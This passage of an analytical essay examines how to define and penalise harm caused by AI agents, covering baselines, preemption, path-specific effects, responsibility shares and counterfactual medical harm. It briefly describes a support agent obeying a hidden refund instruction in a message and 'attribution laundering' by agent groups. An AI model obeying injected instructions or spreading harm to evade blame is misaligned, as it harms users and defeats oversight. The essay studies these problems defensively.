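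A default can also be too low for people who are doing well. Northcott mentions Hanser's example of a Nobel prize winner whose mental ability is reduced by an injury from exceptional to very good. If the default is normal ability, H1 fails and the injury is not a harm. *Counterfactual harm* objects more generally that under H1 no act can harm people whose utility is at or above the default. The designer could set each person's default at their previous level, but that would bring back the problems of using the starting state as a baseline.

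### Who should set it

Beckers and colleagues treat disagreement about defaults as a feature of their approach. In one example, a hospital's AI system overlooks an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The system is more accurate than human doctors overall, but a doctor would probably have found this tumour. The hospital wants to compare the death only with outcomes that were possible under its policy of using the system, while the family wants to compare it with the outcome of a correct diagnosis. Under the definition, they disagree about which default to use, and somebody still has to choose one before the system can use a penalty.

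The manufacturer is a poor choice because it also decides what the car can do. If it leaves the warning out of the car's options, the car can't strictly harm Bob by failing to give one. A regulator could require the designer to include options that a reasonable design would have, or judge the manufacturer separately for leaving them out. The second approach is better for the penalty because the car can choose only among the options it has.

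The agent should not set the default either, or be able to change it. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments by Rigoli and colleagues in which people made different choices in low-value and high-value settings, although the probabilities and possible payments were the same. They suggest that people may have lower defaults in poorer settings. This is plausible psychology, but a default that follows people's expectations would reward an agent for lowering them. If cars injured their drivers often enough for people to expect it, the injuries would stop counting as harm.

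A default that a public body fixes in advance avoids this. For a car, the default could be that nobody on or near the road gets hurt, and the car would be held responsible only for dangers that traffic rules require it to deal with. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing harmful outcomes in multi-agent AI systems, treats omissions similarly. It represents an omission as the absence of an act that some duty required, and follows a legal sequence of duty, breach, causation and harm. Under such a rule, Bob's car would have to protect him from the stationary car, but not from falling down the stairs at home.

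Some philosophers would object that this builds morality into the definition of harm. In *Harm*, Rabenberg says it is generally accepted that a theory of harm should not presuppose that harming is wrong. Beckers and colleagues also want their definition to cover forest fires, which have no duties. The objection applies to a theory of what harm is. A penalty has the narrower purpose of guiding what an agent avoids, and the agent needs to know which dangers are its responsibility.

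## The theft and the bombing that would have happened anyway

The car left its driver better off by steering into the fence than if it had done nothing. An act can also leave its victim exactly as badly off as inaction would have. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals the golf clubs of another man called Bob, but if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Beckers and colleagues describe two neighbouring camps, one sheltering civilian refugees and the other belonging to rebels who are about to attack the refugees and kill them all. A military drone that can't tell the camps apart bombs one to protect the refugees, but it hits their camp and kills them. If it hadn't, the rebels would have killed the same people.

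Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob and that the drone harmed the refugees, although both harms would have happened anyway. Both are cases of preemption, because the first cause stopped a second one from producing the same outcome. In overdetermination, two causes act at the same time and either alone would have been enough, as when two programs delete the same file.

### What a comparison with inaction finds

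Suppose Alice is a robot with an impact penalty. Let A be 1 if Alice steals the clubs, E be 1 if Eve steals them, and B be 1 if Bob keeps them. The equations are

E = 1 − A
B = 1 if A = 0 and E = 0, and otherwise B = 0

Alice steals the clubs, so A is 1, E is 0 and B is 0. If we set A to 0, E becomes 1 and B is still 0, so the theft fails the but-for test. An inaction baseline gives almost the same result, because if Alice did nothing, Bob would keep his clubs only until Eve arrived. Suppose the measure compares inaction rollouts with a discount factor of 0.99 and counts only whether Bob has his clubs. If Eve did not exist, the theft would have an impact of 1. With Eve one step behind, the rollouts differ only at the first step, which has a weight of 1 − 0.99, so the impact is 0.01.

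For the bombing, let D be 1 if the drone bombs the camp and R be 1 if the rebels set out to attack it. K₁ is 1 if the bomb kills the refugees, K₂ is 1 if the rebels kill them, and M is 1 if they die. The equations follow Beckers and colleagues' model of a similar case, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball would have killed him:

K₁ = D
K₂ = 1 if R = 1 and K₁ = 0, and otherwise K₂ = 0
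M = 1 if K₁ = 1 or K₂ = 1, and otherwise M = 0

The table applies Halpern's definition to both models.

| Condition | Theft | Bombing |
|---|---|---|
| AC1: the act and the outcome happened | A = 1 and B = 0: met | D = 1 and M = 1: met |
| AC2 with nothing held fixed (the but-for test) | A = 0 gives E = 1 and B = 0: not met | D = 0 gives K₂ = 1 and M = 1: not met |
| AC2 with one fact held fixed | Hold E at 0; A = 0 then gives B = 1: met | Hold K₂ at 0; D = 0 then gives M = 0: met |
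| AC3: no smaller cause will do | A single event: met | A single event: met |

The theft and the bombing are therefore actual causes. These verdicts are less fragile than the one about the fence, which relied on imagining a car that drives straight at another without hitting it. Here we only have to imagine that Eve doesn't steal and that the rebels don't kill. Halpern says that moral rules and conventions, as well as frequency, help make a situation normal. By that standard, a world in which nobody robs Bob is at least as normal as the actual one, so a designer who ignores abnormal situations can keep the verdict on Alice.

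As with the fence, the verdict on the bombing depends on which variables we choose. If we leave out K₁ and K₂, the bombing and the attack form a cause only together, as if both had struck at the same moment.

### The case for ignoring acts that change nothing

A defender of the counterfactual definition can accept that Alice caused Bob's loss and still deny that an impact measure should penalise it. The purpose of an impact measure is to keep the world from getting worse, and Alice's theft did not leave Bob worse off. He would have lost his clubs anyway, so penalising Alice would only change who has them.

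The drone case strengthens this argument. Suppose there are 100 refugees, and the drone assigns equal probability to the camp it can hit being theirs or the rebels'. If it bombs the camp, 50 refugees die on average. If it does nothing, all 100 die. A penalty for each death it causes would stop the drone from bombing, just as it made the firefighting robot leave its net in place. A comparison with inaction assigns no penalty to bombing.

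Richens and colleagues also argue that an action can be an actual cause of a bad outcome without being harmful. In their example, a soldier is drowning in a river and an officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to save him, and another will shoot if he doesn't. The second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we imagine a rescue but hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't shoot, the soldier lives, so the officer's decision was an actual cause of his death. Yet the officer could not have saved him whatever he decided. This is a good objection to treating every actual cause as harmful, but it is weaker against an impact measure that compares each act with inaction, because the officer did nothing and so has no impact on that measure.

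### Following only some of the causal paths

Richens and colleagues' main measure compares what happened with what a default action would have led to on the same occasion, so it finds no harm in Alice's theft. They deal with preemption by means of path-specific effects. In an ordinary or total effect, a change in the act spreads along every arrow of the causal graph. In a path-specific effect, it spreads only along the paths that the analyst has chosen. We work out each variable again from its equation, using the imagined value of any input that lies on a chosen path and the actual value of every other input. When nothing is uncertain, the harm along a set of paths g is

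max(0, U(y_g) − U(y))

where y is the actual outcome, y_g is the outcome worked out in this way for the default action, and U is the victim's utility.

In the theft, one path runs directly from A to B and another goes through E. To measure the direct harm, we block the arrow from A to E and set A to 0. Eve still responds to the theft that actually happened and stays away, so E is 0 and Bob keeps his clubs. If they are worth 1 to him, the direct harm is 1, while the total harm is 0. The method also applies when someone else reimburses the victim. If Alice takes $50 from Bob's account and Eve gives him $50 out of pity, the theft has a direct harm of $50 and a total harm of zero.

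Blocking the arrow to E has the same effect as holding E at its actual value, which AC2 allows. Beckers and colleagues point out that a suitable choice of paths can reproduce Halpern's verdicts in such cases, though they doubt that it always will. Under AC2, an act is a cause if the outcome depends on it when some set of facts is held fixed, whereas with path-specific effects the analyst chooses which paths to consider. The officer's decision therefore need not count as a harm merely because some contingency makes it a cause.

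Two further examples from Richens and colleagues show that choosing the paths is difficult. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob and so prevents Eve, a better thief, from stealing his $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach them, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The same equations describe both examples. Bob's utility is 1, but it would have been 2 if neither woman had acted and 0 if only Eve had. The direct harm is therefore 1 and the total harm is 0. Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the theft, because it seems wrong to excuse Alice, and the total harm for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob to prevent the torture.

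Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the results. Richens and colleagues answer that a medical researcher must also decide which treatments to compare, and that the question determines the right choice. That answer is fair for someone analysing a single case, but an impact penalty needs a rule that works before anyone has looked at the case, and the equations can't provide one. A penalty that ignored every path through another person's decision would miss an agent that talks Eve into the theft. Path-specific effects therefore hold the backup fixed, as causal definitions do, but the designer must decide when to do so.

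### When doing nothing means crashing

The backup cause can also be the agent's own inaction. Krakovna and colleagues define the "do nothing" action as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. The crash would also spill any coffee in the car, so a stepwise inaction baseline assigns no penalty if the agent jerks the wheel and spills it. The crash plays the same role as Eve's theft. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, the agent also incurs a penalty at each bend for staying on the road.

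A better counterfactual comparison solves this problem. If the agent can turn the wheel smoothly or jerkily, the spill depends on the jerk, because a smooth turn would have kept the car on the road without spilling the coffee. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using "following the road" as the baseline, but they note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. With the initial inaction baseline, the car would still be parked and the spill would count as a side effect, but the incentive for bad offsetting would return.

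No such change of default helps with the golf clubs. Whatever harmless thing Alice does instead, Eve steals them.

### Two agents, one deletion

Suppose two maintenance agents on a company's servers each send a command at the same moment that deletes the customer records. Either command would have been enough, so neither passes the but-for test. Holding facts fixed doesn't help, because the other agent did send its command. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the two commands together are a cause, and each is only part of one. The earlier version that Halpern uses in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* also lets us imagine that the other agent sent no command, which makes each command a cause by itself. A designer who uses the 2015 definition in a penalty should therefore count parts of causes too.

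*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions and can be attributed only to the participating agents together. Agents could also diffuse causation on purpose. In *HANSARD*, a design for investigating harm by groups of AI agents, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) describe "attribution laundering", which spreads a harmful act over interchangeable agents until no single agent makes a difference.

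Lawyers often deal with such cases using the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which Hart and Honoré proposed and Richard Wright developed. Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. Each deletion command counts as a cause because it forms a sufficient set by itself.

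Halpern discusses a more complicated example from Wright. Two factories release 15 and 13 units of effluent, and 14 units are enough to injure someone. The first factory is a cause because its 15 units are sufficient alone. The second factory's 13 units are not sufficient alone, and they are unnecessary when added to the 15. But if we may count just 4 of the first factory's units, the second factory is also a cause, because its 13 units raise the total from 4, which is not sufficient, to 17, which is. Halpern thinks whether the second factory is a cause should depend on whether the first could control the amount it released or could only switch the whole flow on or off.

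Halpern mainly objects that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined. Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for Pamela's death, so Claire seems to be a cause. Wright replies that the set of sufficient conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern answers that Pamela dies whether or not that condition holds, so adding it doesn't make the set any more sufficient. By the same reasoning, the rebels might count as a cause of the deaths of refugees the drone had already killed.

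The NESS test gives only a yes or a no, while Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on the agent. With the two deletion commands, we have to remove one before the other matters, so N is 1 and each agent's degree is 1/2. If the server deleted records only when it received both commands, the loss would already depend on each, so N would be 0 and each agent's degree would be 1. The degrees would then add up to 2 rather than 1, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

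The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives each agent a share of the responsibility. To calculate it, we imagine the agents joining a group one at a time, note how much each adds when it joins, and average over every possible order. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies it to two self-driving cars that meet at a snowy junction. They crash unless at least one stops, and neither brakes. Braking would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop the first car and a 60% chance of failing to stop the second.

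If both had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If only the second had braked, it would have been 0.6, and if only the first had braked, 0.2. The first car's decision not to brake therefore adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if we count it first, and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if we count it second. Its share is the average, 0.64. The second car's share is the average of 0.08 and 0.4, which is 0.24. The first car has the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that would have remained if both had braked.

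For the deletion commands, the measures compare as follows.

| Measure for each agent | Either command is enough | Both commands are needed |
|---|---|---|
| But-for effect | 0 | 1 |
| Halpern's 2015 definition | Part of a cause | A cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley share | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With only two agents, the Shapley value can't distinguish redundant agents from agents that need each other. The degree of responsibility can.

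### Replaying failures

Developers face the same question when a team of language-model agents fails and leaves a long log. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that on Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, the best method that asks another model to read the log found the decisive step only about 14% of the time. Many researchers therefore rerun the recorded task with one thing changed. AgenTracer, also from 2025, replaces an action with a correct one. Shah instead keeps all the earlier steps unchanged, makes the agent choose again at one step, and runs the task forward many times to see how often it still fails.

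Shah's main example is a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out the earlier decision. That decision is hard to find because rerunning the task from an irrelevant early step also makes the agent decide again about the refund. The early step therefore seems to have an effect. To avoid this, Shah chooses the latest step at which deciding again still makes a statistically clear difference.

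A rerun can also succeed by luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites an experiment in which rerunning failed tasks without guidance repaired 6.90% of them. It therefore measures a repair by the difference in success rate between two sets of continuations.

None of this solves the problem of redundancy. *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the one whose correction would restore the right answer or, if no single correction would, the one whose correction reduces the failure most. If two errors would each ruin the answer, correcting only one may not reduce the failure at all. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same weakness in methods that leave out one agent at a time. In one case, the reference values for three agents' contributions were 3, 11 and 0, but leaving out each in turn gave 0, 8 and 0. The method fails completely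 when every agent has a clone on the team, because the clone does the missing agent's work.

Shah uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among steps that jointly cause a failure. In a simulated task that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, the method gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third, irrelevant step about 0. The shares added up to 0.909, compared with a correct total of 0.91. Testing one step at a time gave effects that added up to more than the correct total.

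Sardianos and colleagues propose a fuller treatment of redundancy. They would first replay events with one agent suppressed and all the others free to react, which gives the but-for effect, a total effect. They would then repeat the replay with some other events held at their recorded values, which measures a path-specific effect. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, notes that one agent's action often affects the outcome through the responses of others, just as Alice's theft affects Bob partly by keeping Eve away.

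Pinning catches Alice, because Eve's recorded behaviour was to do nothing. It doesn't catch the two maintenance agents, since each one's recorded behaviour was to delete the records. For such cases, the design also suppresses agents together and calculates

ρ = (v(all) − Σ v(i)) / v(all)

where v(all) is the reduction in the probability of harm from suppressing every agent, and v(i) is the reduction from suppressing agent i alone. If either deletion command is enough, ρ is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If both are needed, it is (1 − 2)/1 = −1. A value near 1 shows that the combination produced the harm although no single agent was decisive. Sardianos and colleagues report Shapley shares next to it. They have not yet tested ρ on systems that are only partly redundant, and they warn that an early-warning version would also react to harmless redundancy, such as spare agents that keep a service running.

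*AUDITA* tested methods of assigning responsibility on teams of agents that solve school mathematics problems, with errors inserted on purpose and every label checked by replay. The average error relative to reference degrees of responsibility was 0.589 for a language-model judge, 0.408 for replay of one site at a time, and 0.223 for Shapley values. The reference was a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure that takes duties into account, so the results show how closely each method matches that definition, and the ranking could change under another one.

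Replay also needs a copy of the world as it was. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, point out that hidden states, irreversible operations and changing outside services limit replay's precision, because a text log can't restore them. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools for this reason. Designers could more easily use replay to train agents in a simulator, which can save every state, than to penalise them for real deletions.

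### Whether a penalty should cover redundant acts

Suppose a server will erase its records at midnight whatever anyone does. An agent could earn 10 points by erasing them at noon and freeing the storage for other work. If the penalty for causing their loss is 60 points, the agent waits until midnight. The records disappear anyway and the penalty only keeps the storage full for another 12 hours, so in this case the objection to penalising acts that change nothing is right.

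The situation is different if the backup is another agent. Suppose each maintenance agent gains 10 points by deleting the records, which would otherwise survive, and the full penalty is again 60. The table shows how much an agent gains or loses by deleting the records compared with not deleting them.

| Penalty | The other agent deletes | The other agent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| For the but-for effect of its own act | +10 | −50 |
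| For both agents whenever the records are lost | +10 | −50 |
| In equal shares for the agents that deleted | −20 | −50 |
| In full for each act that is part of a cause | −50 | −50 |

The but-for penalty doesn't deter an agent from deleting the records if it expects the other to delete them. Both then delete them without penalty, although the records would have survived if both had held back. Penalising the whole team helps if one controller chooses for both agents, but not if they decide separately, because an agent that expects the other to delete the records expects to lose 60 points whatever it does.

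Equal shares of the penalty deter two agents but become too small in a large group. If six others are going to delete the records, a seventh agent that joins them has a share of 60/7, or about 8.6 points, which is less than the 10 it gains. Degrees of responsibility shrink in the same way. They may fairly describe how responsible each agent was, but penalties based on them are too small to deter an agent from joining a large group. Only giving the full penalty to each agent whose action is part of a cause deters every agent, however many others take part.

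The but-for penalty works better when agents act in turn and Eve has the same penalty as Alice. If Alice leaves the clubs alone, Bob's loss would depend on Eve, so Eve leaves them alone too. If Alice can predict this, she knows that Bob would keep his clubs if she didn't steal them, so the penalty applies to her as well. The argument fails if Eve has no penalty, or if Alice wrongly expects Eve to steal.

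It also fails if one agent's choice can remove the next agent's power to prevent the harm. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) give the example of a prisoner who will be executed unless a clemency board and a governor both support mercy. They hold someone responsible only if that person had an option that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. If the board refuses first, the governor can no longer help, and the board could not have guaranteed mercy by agreeing. By this definition neither is responsible, which they call a responsibility gap. They also prove that checking a decision procedure for such gaps is computationally hard in general.

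I think a designer should treat the two kinds of backup differently. The baseline should include a scheduled deletion, because it will happen whatever the agents decide. But a theft or deletion that another agent might choose to commit should not excuse the first agent. The penalty should either hold the other agent's inaction fixed, as Halpern's definition does with Eve, or compare the outcome with a world in which none of the agents acted. The main exception is an act meant to stop the other agent, such as the drone's attempt to hit the rebels, where the total effect matters.

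This rule also makes the penalty less dependent on the agent's forecasts. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that Eve would have failed. If the full penalty is 60 points, a penalty on the expected but-for effect is 6, so Alice takes the clubs if they are worth 10 to her. If the true chance is 50%, the penalty should have been 30 and she should have left them alone. An agent that gains from a theft has a reason to overestimate the chance that another thief would have succeeded, and once it has taken the clubs, nobody can observe what Eve would have done.

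## Two treatments with the same survival rate

Nobody can observe what Eve would have done if Alice had left the clubs alone, and doctors can't observe what would have happened to a patient if they had chosen a different treatment. *Counterfactual harm* begins with a disease that kills half of the people who have it. Drug 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Drug 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. Both drugs therefore have a survival rate of 80%.

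Richens and colleagues assume that resistance to drug 1 and the allergy are each as common among patients who would have recovered untreated as among those who would have died. The results for 1,000 patients are then as follows.

| Patients | Drug 1 | Drug 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have died untreated, but live | 300 | 400 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 200 | 100 |
| Would have lived untreated, and live | 500 | 400 |
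| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0 | 100 |
| All survivors | 800 | 800 |

According to Richens and colleagues, doctors prefer drug 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Comparing death rates with inaction can't explain this preference, since both drugs prevent 300 deaths. The person-by-person penalty from the hurricane case can't explain it either, because without an allergy test, each drug lowers every patient's risk of death from 50% to 20%, so the penalty is zero for both.

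### Expected harm and benefit

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual comparative account into a formula. They define the harm of an action as

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

where the sum is over all possible outcomes y\*. Here a is the action taken, x is the context (whatever is known about the patient beforehand) and y is the actual outcome. The default action ā is the one used for comparison, and Y_ā is the outcome it would have had. U is the patient's utility. The probability comes from a structural causal model of the situation. The benefit b has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

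Let U be 1 if the patient lives and 0 if the patient dies, and let the default be no treatment. If a patient dies after taking drug 2, there is a 50% chance that they would have lived untreated, so the harm in that case is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die, drug 2's expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Anyone who dies after taking drug 1 would also have died untreated, so its expected harm is 0. The expected benefits are 0.3 for drug 1 and 0.4 for drug 2.

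Benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Here that difference is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for both drugs. Drug 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0, while drug 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two drugs.

Under a causal definition, drug 2 causes 200 deaths rather than 100. All 200 patients who die after taking it die of the allergic reaction, but 100 of them would otherwise have died of the disease. If the model has separate variables for death from the reaction and death from the disease, we can hold fixed that the disease did not kill these 100 and imagine them untreated. They then live, so by Halpern's definition the drug caused their deaths too. For a penalty, 100 is the better count, because the disease would have killed the other 100 patients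 anyway. A baseline should include a scheduled deletion for the same reason.

Comparing each patient's outcome with the best available alternative doesn't distinguish between the drugs. Richens and colleagues point out that Beckers and colleagues' measure assigns harm to drug 1, because some patients who die after taking it would have lived with drug 2. If the default utility is the utility of surviving, the expected harm is 0.16 for both drugs.

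The amount of harm still depends on the choice of default action ā. If clinical guidelines require drug 1 and a doctor gives nothing, Richens and colleagues would use drug 1 as the default. A patient who dies untreated would have had a 60% chance of living with drug 1, so the doctor's omission has a harm of 0.6. For a passer-by with no duty to treat anyone, the default is no treatment and the harm is zero.

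### An agent that is averse to harm

To make an agent prefer drug 1, Richens and colleagues replace its utility with

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y)

where λ is the agent's harm aversion. This has the same form as an impact penalty, with λ in the place of β. The expected value of V is 0.8 for drug 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for drug 2, so any positive λ favours drug 1. If only drug 2 is available, the agent uses it as long as 0.8 − 0.1λ is more than 0.5, which means that λ must be below 3.

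Harm aversion differs from ordinary risk aversion. In another of their examples, an investor has put $80 into shares and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that is certain to add $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20. One that maximises the average return minus a multiple of the variance never makes the clever trade, however large the multiple. If it is cautious enough not to increase the stake, it cancels the investment, because it treats ordinary market losses as if its own action had caused them.

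A harm-averse assistant compares each result with leaving the investment alone, so it counts the clever trade as harmless. But it makes this trade only if λ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, as an assistant with no harm aversion would. As with β, a small change in λ can switch the assistant from one extreme policy to another.

### Scores that depend only on outcomes

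Most machine-learning objectives are factual in Richens and colleagues' sense, meaning the score depends only on the action, the context and the actual outcome. Anyone can calculate the average score from records of these. A designer might try to imitate harm aversion with such a score, for example by subtracting more for a death after drug 2 than for one after drug 1.

Suppose conditions change so that everyone who dies after taking drug 1 would have lived untreated, while its survival rate stays at 80%. Its expected harm rises from 0 to 0.2, while that of drug 2 stays at 0.1. The records look the same, so a factual score that favoured drug 1 still favours it, although drug 2 is now less harmful. A factual score that favoured drug 2 would have been wrong before the change.

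Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes maximising that objective strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains under the new conditions. By contrast, maximising the expected value of V is never strictly harmful when λ is positive.

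The theorem assumes that nothing hidden influences both the agent's action and the outcome. It also requires at least two actions besides the default. Finally, the patient's utility must depend enough on the outcome that, for any two of the three actions, the best outcome of one is better than the worst outcome of the other. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated would violate this last condition.

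The proof also limits the agent to particular pairs of actions. Without that limit, the theorem has a trivial exception, because an objective that always rewards the default action never leads to harm by this definition, though it never leads to anything useful either. More importantly, the theorem shows that a bad change exists, not that it is likely.

The comparison also favours the counterfactual objective, because V is calculated with the true causal model. An agent with the right objective but only the survival records could not tell whether drug 1 had started killing people. The theorem therefore shows that an agent needs more than records of outcomes to avoid harm reliably, but not where it could get the extra information.

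### The dose experiment

To test harm aversion on a realistic decision, Richens and colleagues used a published model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The model comes from a meta-analysis of randomised trials and predicts the improvement y in a patient's symptoms, on a standard scale, from the daily dose a in milligrams:

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

Here f is a smooth curve, ε is noise, and θ₁ and θ₂ are normally distributed around 0.937 and −1.156. Because θ₂ is usually negative, the average improvement levels off and then falls as the dose rises. The patient's utility is y and the default is a dose of zero.

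Average improvement is highest at 19.3 mg a day, and a harm aversion of 100 lowers the best dose to 17.3 mg. Close to the best average dose, giving up 0.2% of the average improvement halves the expected harm, and giving up 2% reduces it by 90%.

With the published parameters, Richens and colleagues' formula gives an average improvement of about 10.4 points at 19.3 mg and an expected harm of only about 0.005 points. A 90% reduction in harm is therefore less than 0.005 points per patient, while a 2% loss of benefit is about 0.2 points. Accepting that loss is worthwhile only if harm counts for far more than benefit, as it does when λ is 100.

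The calculation also needs an assumption about how the same patient would have done without the drug. The model gives each patient the same noise ε at every dose, so the noise cancels when we compare two doses, and all the harm comes from the variation in θ₁ and θ₂. In a meta-analysis, such variation usually describes differences between trials, but here it represents differences between patients.

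### What a trial can and cannot reveal

A randomised trial can't test an assumption of this kind, because each patient is either treated or not. Suppose a trial finds that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive. The harm is the share of patients who would live untreated but die if treated. It can't exceed 20%, since only 20% of treated patients die. It could be zero, if all of those 20% would have died anyway. In general, if p₀ is the survival rate without treatment and p₁ the rate with it,

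max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ harm ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

A larger trial measures p₀ and p₁ more precisely but doesn't narrow this range. The true figures, 0 for drug 1 and 0.1 for drug 2, are both within the range from 0 to 0.2, so a trial that records only survival isn't enough to distinguish the two drugs.

More information about the patients can narrow the range of possible harm. Suppose a blood test identifies everyone who would recover untreated. In a trial among these patients, all the untreated patients survive but only 80% of those on drug 2 do. The harm in this group is exactly 0.2, and since the group is half of all patients, the overall harm is 0.1. Tests are rarely that good, so some researchers narrow the range by assuming that the patients who do best without treatment also do best with it. Under the strongest version of that assumption, drug 2 would have a harm of zero.

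The same problem affects another result in *Counterfactual harm*. Richens and colleagues add a term η(10 − 0.5a) to the dose model, where η is random with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that untreated patients vary widely and a higher dose reduces this variation. They report that a risk-averse objective, which subtracts a multiple of the variance, now leads to a dose with less benefit and more harm than the dose with the best average outcome. The table compares the dose with the best average outcome to 17 mg, which a risk-averse objective would select for one choice of the multiple.

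| How a patient's outcomes at two doses are linked | Expected harm at 17 mg | Expected harm at 19.3 mg |
|---|---|---|
| One random trait accounts for all the variation except ε | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| η is a separate trait that the patient has at every dose | 0.59 | 0.87 |

Richens and colleagues' conclusion holds in the first row but not in the second, which follows their equation as written, because there the risk-averse dose does less harm. Both versions predict the same distribution of outcomes at every dose, so no trial could show which is correct. The proof of the general theorem doesn't depend on this example.

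### What an AI believes about the harm it does

Observers can learn no more about an AI's beliefs from its behaviour than they can about individual patients from a trial. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers an AI that acts on an internal causal model. The paper assumes that the AI is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about what would result from each decision are correct. Observers know those results and want to know how much harm the AI believes it is doing.

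With two outcomes, the bounds on this belief are the same as the bounds from a trial. If a grounded AI gives patients drug 2, its behaviour is consistent with believing that the drug harms nobody, or that it harms 20% of them. The theorem as printed uses p₁ where its proof requires 1 − p₁. For these drugs, the printed version would put the harm between 0.3 and 0.5, although only 20% of treated patients die. Observers still learn more about harm than about fairness. The paper also bounds how much better or worse an AI believes a person would have done as a member of another group, and those bounds always have a width of 1.

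The paper also gives bounds for its measure of "causal harm", which came up in Bob's case. Here the measure covers only the untreated patients who survive. Drug 2 would have killed 20% of them, and drug 1 would have killed none. If a random half of the patients in the data received the drug, the bounds are 0 and 0.4 for both drugs.

The 20% figure is the expected harm of 0.1 divided by the share of patients who survive untreated. Unlike Halpern's definition, the measure doesn't hold any facts fixed, so both versions are counterfactual in the terms used here. An auditor who wants to know whether a medical AI believes it is killing people would need evidence about its internal model as well as its choices.

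### Three treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, raise an objection that would remain even if we knew what would have happened to every patient. They imagine patients with latent tuberculosis (TB), an infection that isn't yet active, and rank six outcomes from worst to best:

1. death within a year
2. TB that resists strong antibiotics
3. TB that resists weak antibiotics
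4. latent TB
5. a cure with side effects
6. a cure without side effects

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 have outcome 1, 5/6 have outcome 4 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 have outcome 2, 1/2 have outcome 5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 have outcome 3, 1/6 have outcome 6 |

Strong antibiotics harm the patients who would have kept latent TB but instead develop the worst kind of resistance. Half of all patients develop this resistance, but those who would otherwise have died are better off, and they could make up as much as 1/6 of all patients. The share harmed is therefore between 1/3 and 1/2, and everyone else benefits. Comparing weak antibiotics with strong ones gives the same range.

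A doctor who changes treatment whenever the change helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics harm between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients compared with no treatment, so by the same rule the doctor would go back to no treatment. The example is based on a known puzzle about dice. If each option is a die whose faces show its outcomes as numbers, each die tends to beat one of the others and lose to the third, although all three average 3.5.

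Sawant and Stensrud prefer an "interventionist" definition, under which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the existing standard treatment. This definition needs only the average result of each treatment, which a trial can measure, and it can't produce a circle because it ranks each treatment by a single number. The designer still has to choose the utilities. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed.

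The circle arises because the doctor counts the patients harmed without considering how badly each is harmed. A patient who is cured with side effects instead of without them counts as much as one who dies instead of surviving. Richens and colleagues' measure includes the size of each loss, and with a fixed default it gives each action a single value of V. Their agent would not go round in a circle even if a designer updated the default after every change of treatment. It changes treatment only if the gain in expected utility is at least λ times the expected harm, so expected utility rises with every change that does any harm.

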